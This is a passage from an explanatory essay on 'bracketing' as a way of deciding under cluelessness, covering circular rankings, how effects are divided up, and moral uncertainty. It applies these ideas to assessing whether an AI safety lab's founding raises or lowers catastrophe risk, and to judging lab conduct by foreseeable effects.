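The philosopher Brian Hedden objects to both versions. He argues that being unable to tell which option is better for someone doesn't make the options equally good for them, so a small benefit to someone else need not decide the matter. In the ledger with a range of probabilities, for example, removing 0.05 points of risk didn't settle whether the lab should exist. Kollin and colleagues reply that Hedden assumes the view of reasons they reject. On their bottom-up view, a beneficiary we are clueless about gives us no reason for either option.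 Their main argument for bracketing is that it gives intuitive answers in cases like the donor's, which won't persuade someone who doesn't share the intuition.

### Rankings that go in a circle

Suppose the officials have three plans, and again no idea where the storm will hit.

| Plan | Ann | Ben, storm in the north | Ben, storm in the south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Green | 1 | 20 | 2 |
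| Blue | 0 | 10 | 20 |

When the officials compare Red with Green, they can't tell which is better for Ben, so they prefer Red for Ann's sake. For the same reason, they prefer Green to Blue. But Blue is better than Red for Ben by at least 8, which outweighs Ann's loss of 2, so they prefer Blue to Red. Both versions of bracketing give this circular ranking, because the officials set Ben aside in two of the comparisons but not in the third.

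A circular ranking can lead people to give up something for nothing. The officials start with Red, and someone offers to swap it for a slightly worse version of Red, then for Green, then for Blue. The offers end once they accept one. The officials know that they would accept Blue at the last step, so the second step is a choice between Green and Blue, and they would take Green. The first step is therefore a choice between Green and the worse Red. They take the worse Red, even though they could have kept the original by refusing every swap.

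Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having the officials first discard any plan that is clearly worse in total expected welfare than another they could carry out. Blue is clearly better than either version of Red, so they discard both versions. The officials then use bracketing to compare Green and Blue, and choose Green.

This prevents the pointless loss, but the officials now choose Green over the worse version of Red, even though bracketing ranks that version above Green in a direct comparison. Kollin and colleagues accept this because they give priority to total expected welfare wherever it yields a clear answer. If all three original plans were available at once, Kollin and colleagues would permit choosing any of them.

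They are not confident that their rule for a series of choices is the best one. The rule may fail to recommend gathering information that would make an unclear comparison clear. That would be a significant fault in a rule for safety-focused labs, which exist partly to find out how dangerous AI is.

### The choice of what to set aside

Before he helped to develop bracketing formally, DiGiovanni objected that there are many ways to divide up an action's effects. A donor could be confident that bednets save lives and clueless about everything else, which would favor donating. But the donor could just as well be confident that the donation makes one particular happy, densely populated future less likely, and clueless about everything else, which would favor not donating.

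The formal theory limits this freedom by requiring the units to be beneficiaries, but it doesn't say exactly what a beneficiary is. If beneficiaries are people, which is the natural choice, top-down bracketing gives no answer, because today's actions affect which people will be born. Some happy future people will exist only if the donor buys bednets, and others only if the donor doesn't, so the two groups favor opposite options.

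Using regions of space and time as beneficiaries can avoid this conflict. If different people might occupy the same region depending on the donor's choice, the donor can't tell which option is better for the region and sets that region aside. Jesse Clifton, who helped develop the theory, thinks regions are more likely to give the intuitive answers, but concedes that they don't seem to matter morally.

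DiGiovanni has since extended bracketing to moral uncertainty, setting aside moral views instead of beneficiaries. He imagines someone kicking a puppy. A horrified onlooker might then work harder at an AI safety job, which could make extinction more or less likely. Someone who counts all consequences may therefore be unable to condemn the kick. Most people also give some weight to other moral views, such as following one's conscience, but averaging the views doesn't settle whether the kick is wrong. Suppose the view that counts all consequences has a weight of 0.9 and values the kick at anything from −1,000 to +1,000, while conscience has a weight of 0.1 and values it at −50. The average runs from −905 to +895.

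DiGiovanni would instead act on the largest sets of moral views that together give a clear answer. In this example only conscience gives one, so you shouldn't kick the puppy. He thinks this approach plausibly favors near-term causes, but not always. If a friend on an AI lab's safety team urgently needs advice, giving it sacrifices little on near-term views, so he would give the advice that the long-term views support.

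The problem of division also arises here. DiGiovanni discusses an engineer who finds a dangerous design flaw and can either leak it to the press or report it internally. The engineer gives 60% of her weight to a slightly partial form of consequentialism and 40% to virtue ethics, and either choice is permissible. If she splits each view into two more specific ones, keeping the totals at 60% and 40%, only one choice remains permissible.

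### Applying bracketing to a lab

In the donation case, the donor can separate the effects on the children from the effects on the future. A lab's effects are much harder to separate because its channels mostly affect the same people. Suppose the catastrophe is extinction. If the probability that rivals copy the lab's precautions is between 0.3 and 0.7, as before, founding the lab changes every living person's chance of dying in the catastrophe by between −0.3 and +0.5 points.

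Bottom-up bracketing would set aside all eight billion people. Top-down bracketing doesn't help either. The same disaster would kill everyone, so adding more people makes the possible effect larger without making its direction clearer.

The result changes if we treat short periods of people's lives as the beneficiaries. The lab's customers would clearly benefit from its products in the years before any catastrophe could happen, so bracketing would favor founding the lab. The benefit is real, but it is a strange basis for judging a company whose purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, and the same reasoning would favor its most reckless competitor.

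Bracketing is more useful when a lab's choice has a clear effect that can be separated from its effect on the catastrophe. For example, a lab might be choosing between two data center sites, one of which would expose local people to more air pollution in the next few years. If nobody can tell which site makes a catastrophe more likely, the lab can still choose the cleaner one.

If an assessor sets aside channels instead of people, and deletes channel C because its direction is unclear, A and B alone still range from −0.6 to +0.8 points, so the lab could raise or lower risk. The result also depends on how the assessor groups the channels. An assessor could reasonably combine A and C, since both concern the race, or B and C, since both involve what other developers do.

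| Grouping | Set aside | What remains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separately | C: −1.0 to +1.0 | A and B: −0.6 to +0.8 | Unclear |
| A and C together, B separately | A and C: −0.8 to +2.0 | B: −0.8 to −0.2 | Lowers risk |
| B and C together, A separately | B and C: −1.8 to +0.8 | A: +0.2 to +1.0 | Raises risk |

A supporter and a critic could therefore follow the same rule, use the same estimates and reach opposite verdicts. This is DiGiovanni's objection about dividing up effects, applied to a lab.

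### Conduct and effect

What a lab could foresee matters more when we judge its conduct than when we estimate its effect on risk. Suppose a lab tests a model carefully, asks outside experts how rivals are likely to respond, and then releases it. A rival panics for reasons nobody could have anticipated and deploys a dangerous system. The release raised risk, but the lab acted reasonably. If another lab skipped the tests and avoided accidents by luck, we could still criticize it for recklessness.

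It is fair to judge a lab by the effects it could have foreseen with reasonable effort. If we counted only the effects its staff thought of, a lab could improve its record by not looking for others. Open Philanthropy's published case for funding OpenAI, for example, contained no estimate of how much the money might speed up AI. That possibility was foreseeable, so we can criticize the omission without knowing whether the grant raised or lowered risk.

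A lab may also foresee an effect without knowing whether it will raise or lower risk. Anthropic's founders could expect rivals to react to a new competitor, even if they couldn't predict how. We can ask whether they considered that a race might start, watched for signs of one and were prepared to change course.

The firefighter reply and bracketing are advice about how to act with limited knowledge, so they can help in judging conduct. Someone could follow either carefully and still make a catastrophe more likely. The claim that effects fade is about the effects themselves, and narrowing the outcome changes which effect the assessor is estimating.

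An assessor who leaves out channel C because nobody can predict rivals' behavior has not estimated the lab's net effect. That effect depends on what rivals actually do, whether or not anyone could have predicted it.
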